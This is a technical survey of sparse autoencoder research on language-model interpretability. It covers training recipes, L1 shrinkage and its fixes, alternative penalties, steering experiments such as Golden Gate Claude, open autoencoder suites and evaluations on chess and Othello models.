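"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" scored 150 latents per dictionary for interpretability and compared them with individual entries of the activation vector, random directions, and directions found by two older methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The latents scored far higher in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer. Individual scores varied a lot. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, one described as representing the number "5" and some names scored 0.57, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one described as representing actions scored −0.11.

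A latent can match a description without affecting what the model does. To test for effects, Cunningham and colleagues used sentences in which, say, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". They ran the larger Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the latents' values. Then they ran it on the original sentence and swapped in the saved values, a few latents at a time, until the model's predictions resembled those for the Vanessa version.

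This took fewer replacements, and smaller changes to the activation, than the same procedure with principal components. The advantage came from the sparsity penalty, since a dictionary trained with λ = 0 did not have it. But dictionaries with a larger λ reconstructed the activations less accurately, so they could not bring the predictions as close to the target, however many latents were replaced.

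The same paper gave early evidence that reconstruction errors make the model's predictions worse. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's output, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and a perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The error at this one layer therefore increased the average loss by ln(40/25), or 0.47. Sharkey later pointed to the L1 penalty as one source of error, because it makes active latents too small.

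### Towards Monosemanticity: one small model in detail

Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer transformer a few weeks later, in October 2023. They worked on its MLP layer, the block of 512 ordinary neurons that follows attention. The dictionary they analyzed most closely had 4,096 latents.

One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which its value is above 5. The latent has no equivalent neuron, since the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When Bricken and colleagues prompted the model with the numbers 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the generated text was consistent with the latent representing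 Arabic script.

They had chosen that latent because it was easy to test. For a fairer sample, one author scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Neurons often seem to have a single meaning when a reader sees only the strongest examples, so he judged examples from across the whole range of activity. On a scale up to 14, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. The sample was small, with 162 latents and neurons in total.

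Automated tests with Anthropic's model Claude gave a similar result. Claude saw only an explanation of when a latent is active and had to pick out the tokens that the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

The dictionary also revealed features that nobody had thought to look for. With 512 latents, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. With 4,096, three did. Bricken and colleagues call this division of one latent into several narrower ones feature splitting. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third had no obvious pattern until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text. A method that starts from a list of labelled concepts would probably have missed this.

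To check whether the features were artifacts of the autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, then trained a dictionary for it. The new dictionary contained an Arabic latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original. Across all latents, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The latents are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but both models learned from the same text, so the latents could still reflect the data more than the model.

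For the other check, they shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The scrambled model had a higher median score than the real one on automated scoring of when latents activate, because many of its latents responded to one particular token, which is easy to explain and predict. But the scrambled model's latents had no predictable effect on its output, and the human scorer rated them lower. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found similar automated scores for random and trained transformers across several model sizes, which is one reason researchers came to doubt such scores.

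Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the 4,096-latent reconstruction recovered 79% of the loss, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents with a low λ recovered 94.5%. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom Bricken and colleagues had invited to comment, reproduced the main result on an open model. He released two trained autoencoders, rough training code and a tutorial, which made it much easier for others to start.

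### The L1 recipe

Bricken and colleagues also described their training procedure in enough detail for others to copy. They ran the transformer on 40 million pieces of text, took activations from 250 tokens in each, and shuffled them so that every batch contained activations from many different texts. They then trained the autoencoder for a million steps without reusing any activation.

The first choice is the size of the dictionary, usually given as an expansion factor. This is the number of latents divided by the number of entries in the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and rarer features kept appearing even at the largest size.

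Researchers set λ by sweeping over several values. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural choice of λ. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would identify the best autoencoder but found none, so they combined L0, the reconstruction error, the number of latents in use and their own reading of the latents.

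Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of informal notes, gives results from such a sweep. Every autoencoder has 131,072 latents. The error is normalised, and lower is better.

| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
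| | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The same λ gives very different values of L0 for different sets of activations. At λ = 2, reconstructing the four-layer model's MLP activations takes more than twice as many latents as reconstructing the one-layer model's. Anthropic had already rescaled each set of activations so that their average length was the square root of the number of entries, which was intended to make λ comparable across models.

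Without that rescaling, λ would carry over even less well. Doubling every activation doubles the latent values needed to reconstruct it. The L1 penalty then doubles but the squared error quadruples, so λ has to double to keep the same balance.

L0 can also change substantially while the loss barely changes. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. The loss includes L1 but not L0, so training does not directly favor the sparser result.

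Some latents die during training, and Bricken and colleagues revived them by resampling. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they identified every latent that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the loss on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of its loss, which favored badly reconstructed activations. The drawn activation, scaled to length 1, became the latent's new dictionary direction. They set the latent's encoder row to the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the active latents' encoder rows, and reset its bias to zero. The revived latent therefore responded weakly, and only to inputs like the one drawn, which limited the disruption to the rest of the network. The loss still jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training fail.

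### Closing the rescaling loophole

Unless the length of the dictionary directions is constrained, training can lower the L1 penalty without making the code sparser. Dividing a latent's encoder row and bias by 10 and multiplying its dictionary direction by 10 cuts its penalty by 90% but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Because ReLU(z/10) equals ReLU(z)/10, the latent is still active on the same inputs, so L0 is unchanged too.

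One way to close the loophole is to fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1, as Sharkey, Cunningham, Bricken and their colleagues did. The decoder can't grow, so shrinking a latent damages the reconstruction. The simplest implementation rescales each direction to length 1 after every training step. Bricken and colleagues also removed the part of the gradient that points along the direction before each step, which lowered the loss slightly. They did this because their optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients, and with rescaling alone these averages include changes in length that the rescaling then undoes.

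The other solution lets the directions have any length but charges for it:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2.$$

The penalty now depends on f_i‖d_i‖, the length of the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction, so dividing f_i by 10 and multiplying d_i by 10 leaves the penalty unchanged.

Anthropic adopted this version in April 2024 and considered it the most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. After training, multiplying each encoder row and bias by ‖d_i‖ and dividing d_i by the same number gives an autoencoder with unit-length directions, identical reconstructions and the same penalty. Both methods therefore allow the same solutions at the same loss, so any advantage of the second must come from how training finds a solution. The size of that advantage is hard to determine because Anthropic made several other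 changes at the same time and did not test each one separately.

One of those changes was to start λ at zero and raise it steadily to its final value, typically 5, over the first 5% of training. Another was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to its own direction. With the new setup, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and Anthropic dropped resampling. Neither way of closing the loophole prevents shrinkage, which Anthropic listed as a remaining problem.

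### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is so simple that its latents mostly track tokens and their immediate context. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large model at a reasonable cost. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the April recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model, with λ = 5. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead.

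Templeton and colleagues first trained many smaller autoencoders to plan the large runs. The lowest loss they could reach fell smoothly as they used more computation, roughly following a power law, so they could estimate in advance how long to train a large dictionary. This method treats the training loss, including the L1 penalty, as a measure of quality. They found that a low loss went along with interpretable latents when λ was 5, but had little confidence that the loss was the best measure.

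"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared the interpretability of 100 random latents from its smallest dictionary with that of 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations of both and used them to predict activity. On average, its predictions were clearly more accurate for the latents. For 82% of the latents checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so these latents were not just copies of neurons.

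The latents were more abstract than those from the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages, and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other bugs, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents errors in code.

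They then changed these latents by hand, a technique called steering:

- With the code-error latent at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. With the latent at a large negative value, it gave the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.
- A latent for functions that add numbers, held at five times its maximum, made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. It explained that the function returns the sum.
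- With the bridge latent at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic let the public try Golden Gate Claude for 24 hours. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives examples of its responses, including advice to spend $10 on the bridge toll and a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge.

Steering showed that a latent could change behaviour in a way that matched its label, even in contexts where it was normally inactive. But steering used values several times the latent's natural maximum, so it gave little evidence of what the latent does at ordinary strength. An experiment in Anthropic's April notes used changes closer to that range. Jack Lindsey set individual latents in a four-layer model to zero or doubled them, and compared the effect with that of other changes of the same size to the activation. The model's loss was more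 sensitive to changes in the latents than chance would explain, although Lindsey described the results as preliminary.

Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security flaws in code, which interested people working on AI safety. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from these latents, because a model needs some representation of lying to process a story about a liar.

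### Open suites and work since 2024

By then other laboratories had taken up the method. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* described a single latent in GPT-2 XL that steered the model towards anger better than an existing vector built for that purpose. Steering towards weddings gave more mixed results. The interpretability company Goodfire applied Anthropic's April settings to Llama 3, adjusting only λ. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, Goodfire explained that it chose the simpler L1 version because newer designs, though better on some measures, seemed to produce latents that were active very often.

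Training autoencoders for every layer of a model is expensive, but open suites let most researchers use ones that were already trained. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with separate autoencoders for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. It covers only selected layers of the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemma Scope as the first large open suite and lists several successors, including Llama Scope for Llama 3.1, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope.

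Another suite of sparse autoencoders, published by He and colleagues in June 2026, covers three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Like Gemma Scope, it replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty. The team also used latents to steer the models towards refusing requests, although they counted any reply containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. Anthropic had also moved away from L1. In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues published an updated setup that borrowed techniques from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' work on alternatives to L1.

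Some recent applications depend mainly on the latents being readable. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Dugan, McDougall and colleagues wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions a teacher or editor could inspect. They adapted Gemma Scope autoencoders to the detection data and had a language model describe each latent. They then trained a linear classifier on only the latents whose descriptions predicted their activity well. A user can therefore see the reasons for each decision as a short list of described latents.

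Accuracy here means the chance that a detector scores a random AI-written text higher than a random human-written one. On text similar to the training data, a conventional fine-tuned detector scored 99.8% and the readable detector scored 96.9%. On a separate test set with different kinds of text, the conventional detector fell to 85.6%, while the readable one scored 95.3%.

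## Shrinkage and the first repairs, early 2024

Cunningham and colleagues had found that an autoencoder's reconstructions made Pythia-70M's predictions much worse, but it was unclear how much of the damage the L1 penalty caused. In February 2024, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey looked for the penalty's effect in the same model. They called this effect feature suppression, though many later papers call it shrinkage.

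### What one latent should lose

Wright and Sharkey begin with a single feature that is either absent or present with strength g. The feature has its own dictionary direction of length 1, and the encoder outputs a when the feature is present and zero otherwise. Their loss averages the squared error over the d entries of the activation, and they write c for the sparsity coefficient. If the feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, the average loss is

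$$p\left[\frac{(g-a)^2}{d} + c\,a\right].$$

Its slope is zero when −2(g − a)/d + c = 0, so the best output is

$$a = g - \frac{cd}{2}.$$

This is the soft-thresholding rule again, with λ = cd. The frequency p multiplies the whole loss, so it does not affect the answer.

Wright and Sharkey trained their autoencoders with c = 0.002 on activations with 512 entries, so λ is 1.024 and every active latent should lose 0.512. A feature of strength 10 is read as 9.49, or 5% too low, and one of strength 2 is read as 1.49, or 26% too low. A feature of strength 0.5 disappears.

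### Short reconstructions in Pythia-70M

If the latents are too small, the reconstructions should be shorter than the activations. Wright and Sharkey trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the residual stream at each of the model's six layers, then divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original activation. The table gives the average ratio, the squared error, and the model's perplexity when it runs on the reconstructions. The "after" columns give the same measurements after they repaired the autoencoders.

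| Layer | L0 | Length ratio before | after | Squared error before | after | Perplexity before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.0159 | 0.0154 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.0270 | 0.0257 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.0431 | 0.0379 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 38.5 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.0507 | 0.0454 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.0645 | 0.0582 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
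| 6 | 80.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1167 | 0.1024 | 73.2 | 61.3 |

In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were between 11% and 16% too short. The last layer had almost no shortfall.

### Fine-tuning without the penalty

The repair was to train the finished autoencoder a little longer on the squared error alone. Without a penalty, nothing keeps the code sparse, so Wright and Sharkey froze part of the network. They added a scaling factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, and tried six choices of which parameters to train along with it. Whenever they trained any part of the encoder, even just its biases, many more latents became active. With the encoder frozen, the same latents stay active on the same inputs, so L0 does not change.

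Training only the scaling factors reduced the squared error by an average of 6% and closed 16% of the gap between the model's perplexity on the reconstructions and its normal perplexity. Also training the dictionary directions and the decoder's bias reduced the error by 9% and closed 24% of the gap. In a control run, continuing the original training, penalty included, for the same number of tokens changed neither the error nor the gap by more than half a percent. Most versions of the repair converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, compared with 600 million for the original training.

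A single scaling factor only partly corrects a constant reduction in activation strength. Suppose a latent's true strength is 2 on half of the inputs where it is active and 5 on the other half, and the autoencoder outputs 1.49 and 4.49. Correcting these values exactly would take factors of 1.34 and 1.11. The single factor with the lowest squared error is about 1.14, which gives 1.69 and 5.10, so the weak value is still too low and the strong one is now too high. Adding 0.512 to every active value would fix both, but it would also raise an accidental value of 0.01 to 0.52. Neither method can restore a feature that the penalty has set to zero.

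Wright and Sharkey also used the fine-tuned factors to test their theory. If every latent loses the same amount, weaker latents need larger factors, and a latent's frequency shouldn't matter. In layer 5, the factor did fall as strength rose, with a correlation of −0.71 on a log scale, but it also rose with frequency (0.79). They then looked at how much fine-tuning added to each latent's average value, which should be the same for all latents under the theory. The added amount had almost no correlation with strength (−0.08) but still a clear one with frequency (0.57).

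Frequently active latents therefore shrank more than the theory predicts. Wright and Sharkey suggested that frequency could matter because a rare latent is more likely to be activated by accident, through interference from similar directions, and this noise lowers the value the encoder learns for it. But that effect would shrink rare latents rather than frequent ones, so the frequency result remained unexplained. Fine-tuning with a frozen encoder can't correct the effect either.

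Statisticians had long used a similar repair. As Gao and colleagues point out, the relaxed Lasso of 2007 uses the Lasso to choose predictors and then re-estimates their coefficients. Other interpretability researchers soon adopted the autoencoder version. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes fine-tuning the decoder and scaling factors with the encoder frozen, partly to undo damage from removing unwanted latents. Anthropic called such fine-tuning plausibly helpful in its April 2024 notes but did not include it in its recipe. The same month, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that correcting the values of a finished L1 autoencoder recovers only a small part of the improvement available from training it differently.

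### How much of the error is shrinkage?

The length ratio exaggerates shrinkage, because a reconstruction that misses some features is too short even if every active latent has the right value. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has a direction for the first coordinate but none for the second. The best reconstruction is (3, 0). Its length is 3 and the activation's is 5, so the ratio is 0.6 even though there is no shrinkage.

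Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a measure without this fault, the relative reconstruction bias:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{mean of } \hat{x}\cdot x}.$$

Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that any single rescaling can reach. If γ is 1, the reconstructions have no overall bias, and if it is below 1, they are too small. In the example, the numerator and denominator are both 9, so γ is 1. With an L1 penalty of λ = 1, the latent would fall from 3 to 2.5, and γ would be 6.25/7.5, or 0.83, which is the same as the ratio of the shrunken latent to its true value.

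By this measure, L1 autoencoders still showed shrinkage on both a one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, and the shrinkage got worse as λ increased. The measure also shows why a length ratio of 1 was the wrong target for Wright and Sharkey's repair. Any imperfect autoencoder would have some of the shortfall that remained in layers 1 to 5.

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage more directly. They froze the decoder and adjusted the values of the latents active on each input, keeping them non-negative, to minimize reconstruction error. In ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, the values rose on average. In their TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, the values changed less and showed no overall tendency to rise or fall.

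Bal (2026) repeated the test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy model that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. Searching for better values for an L1 autoencoder's active latents raised them by 22.5% on average and removed 91.2% of the squared error. The drop in error does not measure shrinkage alone, although Bal treats both numbers as evidence of it. In a TopK autoencoder with about the same L0, the search barely changed the average value but still reduced the error by 64.8%, so it also corrects encoder mistakes unrelated to the penalty. It can remove far more error than Wright and Sharkey's repair because it chooses new values for every input, whereas they learned one factor per latent.

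Shrinkage also doesn't account for all the damage to the language model's predictions. Wes Gurnee compared autoencoder reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, and shrinkage did not explain the difference. However, the result depends on how the random vectors are chosen. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites follow-up work in which the difference disappeared with another kind of perturbation.

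A later form of fine-tuning suggests that shrinkage is not the only source of damage. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added a loss term for the last 25 million training tokens that measures how far the reconstruction shifts the language model's predicted probabilities. On every batch, he rescaled this term to match the squared error and halved the sum of the two, so that λ kept its usual meaning. The added term reduced the extra cross-entropy loss caused by the reconstructions by 20% to 50%.

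The L1 penalty stayed on during this stage, and both ReLU and TopK autoencoders benefited, so much of the improvement must come from something other than undoing shrinkage. Small trainable adapters gave similar gains, but combining them with the fine-tuning added little, so Karvonen suspects all of these methods fix the same easily corrected error. The effect on interpretability was mixed. In ReLU autoencoders, individual latents became better at tracking known concepts, but removing latents became less effective at stopping a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.

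### Penalties that ease off

Fine-tuning comes after the autoencoder has already learned its dictionary under the L1 penalty. Several groups instead changed the shape of the penalty during training. If one latent has to match a target x and the penalty is λP(f), its best nonzero value satisfies

$$f = x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}P'(f),$$

where P′(f) is the slope of the penalty at f. The slope of L1 is always 1, so a latent loses λ/2 however strong it is. If the slope falls as f grows, strong latents lose less.

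The square root of f is a simple example, with slope 1/(2√f). With a target of 4 and λ = 1, L1 gives 3.5 and the square root gives about 3.87. The table compares the slopes of five penalties and the value each gives for that target.

| Penalty | Slope at 0.01 | at 0.1 | at 1 | at 4 | Value for a target of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f (L1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.50 |
| √f | 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
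| f to the power 0.2 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 3.97 |
| tanh f | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.001 | 4.00 |
| f/(f + 0.2) | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 3.99 |

All the penalties below the first row are concave, so they flatten out as f grows. This reduces shrinkage but makes training harder. The slope of the square root is 5 at f = 0.01 and 50 at f = 0.0001, so the penalty pushes hardest on latents that are only just active. It may push a latent back to zero when it has only started to represent something useful.

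For example, suppose the target is 1.2 and λ = 1. Under the square-root penalty, the loss is 1.44 at f = 0, rises to a peak of about 1.55 near f = 0.05, then falls to its lowest value, about 1.04, near f = 0.94. Gradient descent that starts between zero and the peak ends at zero, the worse of the two minima. The L1 loss has a single minimum, at f = 0.7, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. With thousands of latents, each of which might get stuck at zero, the loss under a concave penalty can have a very large number of local minima.

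Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann reported results for the square-root penalty on Pythia-70M. They were less concerned with shrinkage than with weak activations, which were often hard to interpret. In an ordinary L1 autoencoder, setting all values below a fixed threshold to zero could halve L0, but it raised the model's cross-entropy loss by about 0.08. A penalty that pushes weak values harder toward zero might remove them during training instead.

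At most values of L0, the square-root penalty gave a lower cross-entropy loss than L1. The biggest change was in the length of the reconstructions, which became much closer to the length of the activations, as expected with less shrinkage. The median active value rose from 0.28 to 0.43. But below an L0 of about 15, the square root did worse than L1, and a fourth root did worse than the square root. The new autoencoders also had more latents that were almost never active, and Anthropic had found that such latents were mostly uninterpretable.

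### The tanh penalty and its dense latents

Anthropic tried a different curve in its February 2024 notes:

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf).$$

Near zero, this penalty has slope A, so it pushes a barely active latent toward zero as strongly as an L1 penalty with coefficient A would. For strongly active latents it levels off at A/B, so it barely shrinks them. Unlike the square-root penalty, it is never steeper than that L1 penalty.

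The autoencoders recovered more of the model's loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to latents that were active on a large share of tokens, over 10% for the most frequent. There were many more of these than under L1. Neither varying A and B over a wide range nor making small changes to the architecture eliminated them.

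One possible explanation is that L1 discourages dense latents by penalizing strong activations more heavily. L1 penalizes a latent with a value of 10 ten times as much as one with a value of 1, so a strong latent that is active on many tokens incurs a large total penalty. Under tanh, the penalty levels off as the activation grows. If this were the whole explanation, a large enough tanh penalty should still eliminate the dense latents, but Anthropic found that it did not. Anthropic set the method aside and described Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning as a more promising direction.

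An experiment on the first layer of GPT-2 small had a similar result with the penalty f/(f + 0.2), where f is a latent's activation. Summed over latents, this is close to a count of the active ones, since the penalty is 0.05 for an activation of 0.01, 0.83 for an activation of 1, and never more than 1. One autoencoder trained with it had 6% fewer active latents and 30% lower squared error than a public L1 autoencoder for the same layer. A similar one had seven latents that were active on more than a fifth of tokens, while the L1 autoencoder had none. Several of the seven seemed to track a token's position in the text, which is interpretable.

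The improvement depended on both the new penalty and another term in the loss, which discouraged latents from being active on fewer than one token in 100,000. Without this term, at least half the latents died and the error was several times higher. With this term but an ordinary L1 penalty, the error was about as low as with both changes, but roughly twice as many latents were active.

Anthropic softened its criticism of the tanh penalty in June 2024, after finding that several methods that reduce shrinkage produce dense latents. With about 100 active latents per token, dozens of latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens, and most of these seemed uninterpretable. With far fewer active latents per token, the dense latents looked reasonable. Anthropic concluded that the tanh penalty "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large, very sparse dictionaries.

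### Annealing the penalty

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to get the benefit of a concave penalty without its bad local minima. Their method, p-annealing, uses the penalty

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i^{\,p_s},$$

where s is the training step. For the first 10,000 steps, p is 1, so the penalty is ordinary L1. It then falls steadily to 0.2 by the end of training. The easier L1 problem leads the autoencoder to a reasonable solution, which the concave penalty then refines. When they started with a low p in early experiments, training was more likely to get stuck.

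Suppose a code has three active latents, with activations of 4, 1 and 0.1. When p is 1, the strongest latent accounts for 78% of the penalty and the weakest for 2%. When p is 0.2, their shares are 45% and 21%. Lowering p makes the penalty depend much more on how many latents are active than on how strong they are.

Lowering p also changes the total size of the penalty, which falls from 5.1 to 2.95 in this example. Karvonen and colleagues therefore adjust λ at every step:

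$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\,\frac{\sum f^{\,p_s}}{\sum f^{\,p_{s+1}}},$$

where the sums run over the latents in recent batches. Each change in p then leaves the total penalty about the same. With a constant λ, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a fixed p.

Their L1 baseline uses the length of the error instead of its square, as in the standard loss. The slope of the length equals the slope of the square divided by twice the length, so λ in this baseline has the same effect as 2λ times the current error length in the standard loss. This means that no constant factor converts one λ to the other, and that inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly receive a stronger sparsity penalty.

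### Judging the penalties on board games

The tanh result had shown that a better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction did not guarantee readable latents. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a test based on features they could specify in advance, so they trained autoencoders on two small language models that predict moves in chess and Othello. The models' input is only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that they represent the board state internally. A good dictionary should therefore contain features for properties such as "there is a knight on f3".

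They scored each autoencoder in two ways, both based on the F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many true cases it catches:

- Coverage asks whether single latents match single properties. For each property, it takes the latent that detects it best and records its F1 score. The coverage is the average over all properties.
- Board reconstruction asks whether the latents together reveal the whole board. It first finds latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some property. It then uses them to predict the boards in 1,000 new games, and scores the predictions with F1.

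The table gives the best scores for piece positions. A linear probe is a classifier trained directly on the model's activations, using the correct answers as labels.

| Score | Autoencoder on an untrained model | Autoencoder on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
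| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Whenever such a latent fires, there is a white pawn on e4, but the latent doesn't fire on most boards that have a pawn there.

Annealed autoencoders consistently did better than those with a constant L1 penalty, both on coverage and on the usual plot of loss recovered against L0. They matched Gated autoencoders, a design from the same spring that needed more compute, about equally well on coverage and on reducing shrinkage, although the Gated ones sometimes recovered more of the model's loss. Shrinkage was mild in chess (γ around 0.98) and larger in Othello (γ around 0.80).

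The gain in coverage is more informative, because reduced shrinkage alone would be unlikely to produce it. For coverage, a latent counts as on when its value exceeds some fraction of its maximum. Multiplying the latent by a constant does not change the result of this test, so Wright and Sharkey's scaling factors could not have raised the score. The annealed penalty must have changed when latents fire, and probably which features they represent.

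The scores still depend on which properties the researchers chose, because a latent that tracks a real property they didn't list adds nothing to either score. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to models of ordinary language.

*Research Report*, an online account of experiments with another Othello model, compares a wider range of penalties. It counts how many of 180 facts about the board at least one latent identifies well. This means that, at least 90% of the time, the latent activates more strongly on a random board where the fact is true than on a random board where it is false. An autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty identified 29 facts, compared with 33 for the best autoencoder in the earlier experiment that the author was reproducing. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty identified one.

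A smoothed version of L0 found 38, but almost a third of its latents had values above 1 on a typical input, so its code was hardly sparse. Another penalty equals k whenever k latents are equally active, whatever their strength, so shrinking them all by the same factor does not reduce it. It found 21, fewer than L1. Two methods that limited the number of active latents directly, without a penalty, found 43 and 45. The author chose settings partly by intuition and did not regard any of these results as strong evidence for replacing L1.

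### Activations of uneven size

Relative shrinkage also depends on the scale of the activations. With λ = 2, a latent's value falls by 1 whether its true value is 10 or 100, a loss of 10% or 1% respectively. Activations differ in length between models and between layers of the same model, so the same λ causes different relative shrinkage and a different L0 across them.

Anthropic's rescaling sets the average length of the activations to the square root of their number of entries, which is 22.6 for 512 entries. If a single latent accounts for the whole activation in both layers of the example, it now loses 1 out of 22.6 in each, or about 4%. The rescaling makes the shrinkage equal across the two layers but does not remove it. It also leaves the relative differences between tokens in the same layer unchanged, because it multiplies every token's activation by the same constant.

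The normalised sparse autoencoder, another proposal from 2024, goes further and limits the latents themselves:

$$f(x) = \tanh\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}} + \varepsilon)\big).$$

No latent can exceed 1, so the size of the reconstruction has to come from the dictionary directions, which may have any length. The term ε is random noise. Without it, training could lower the L1 penalty by making every latent tiny and every direction very long, which unit-length directions were meant to prevent. The noise obscures tiny latents, so training pushes each latent towards either zero or a value close to 1. The L1 norm of the code then roughly equals L0. The method also multiplies each layer's penalty by the square of the layer's average activation length, to match the scale of the squared error.

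On GPT-2 small, the reconstructions had almost the right length, and layers with larger activations no longer had a higher L0. The language model performed about as well with these reconstructions as with those of ordinary L1 autoencoders, but training took longer and the squared error was slightly higher. The dictionary also contained nearly parallel directions, possibly because a latent that is nearly always 0 or 1 can't represent how strong a feature is, so the dictionary would need several copies of the feature's direction with different lengths.

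Scaling matters more for a tanh penalty than for L1. Under L1, a change in λ can make up for larger activations. A tanh penalty starts to level off at a particular value of f, and no change to λ moves that point. The January 2025 setup from Anthropic brought the tanh penalty back and combined it with scaled inputs:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(4 f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2\big).$$

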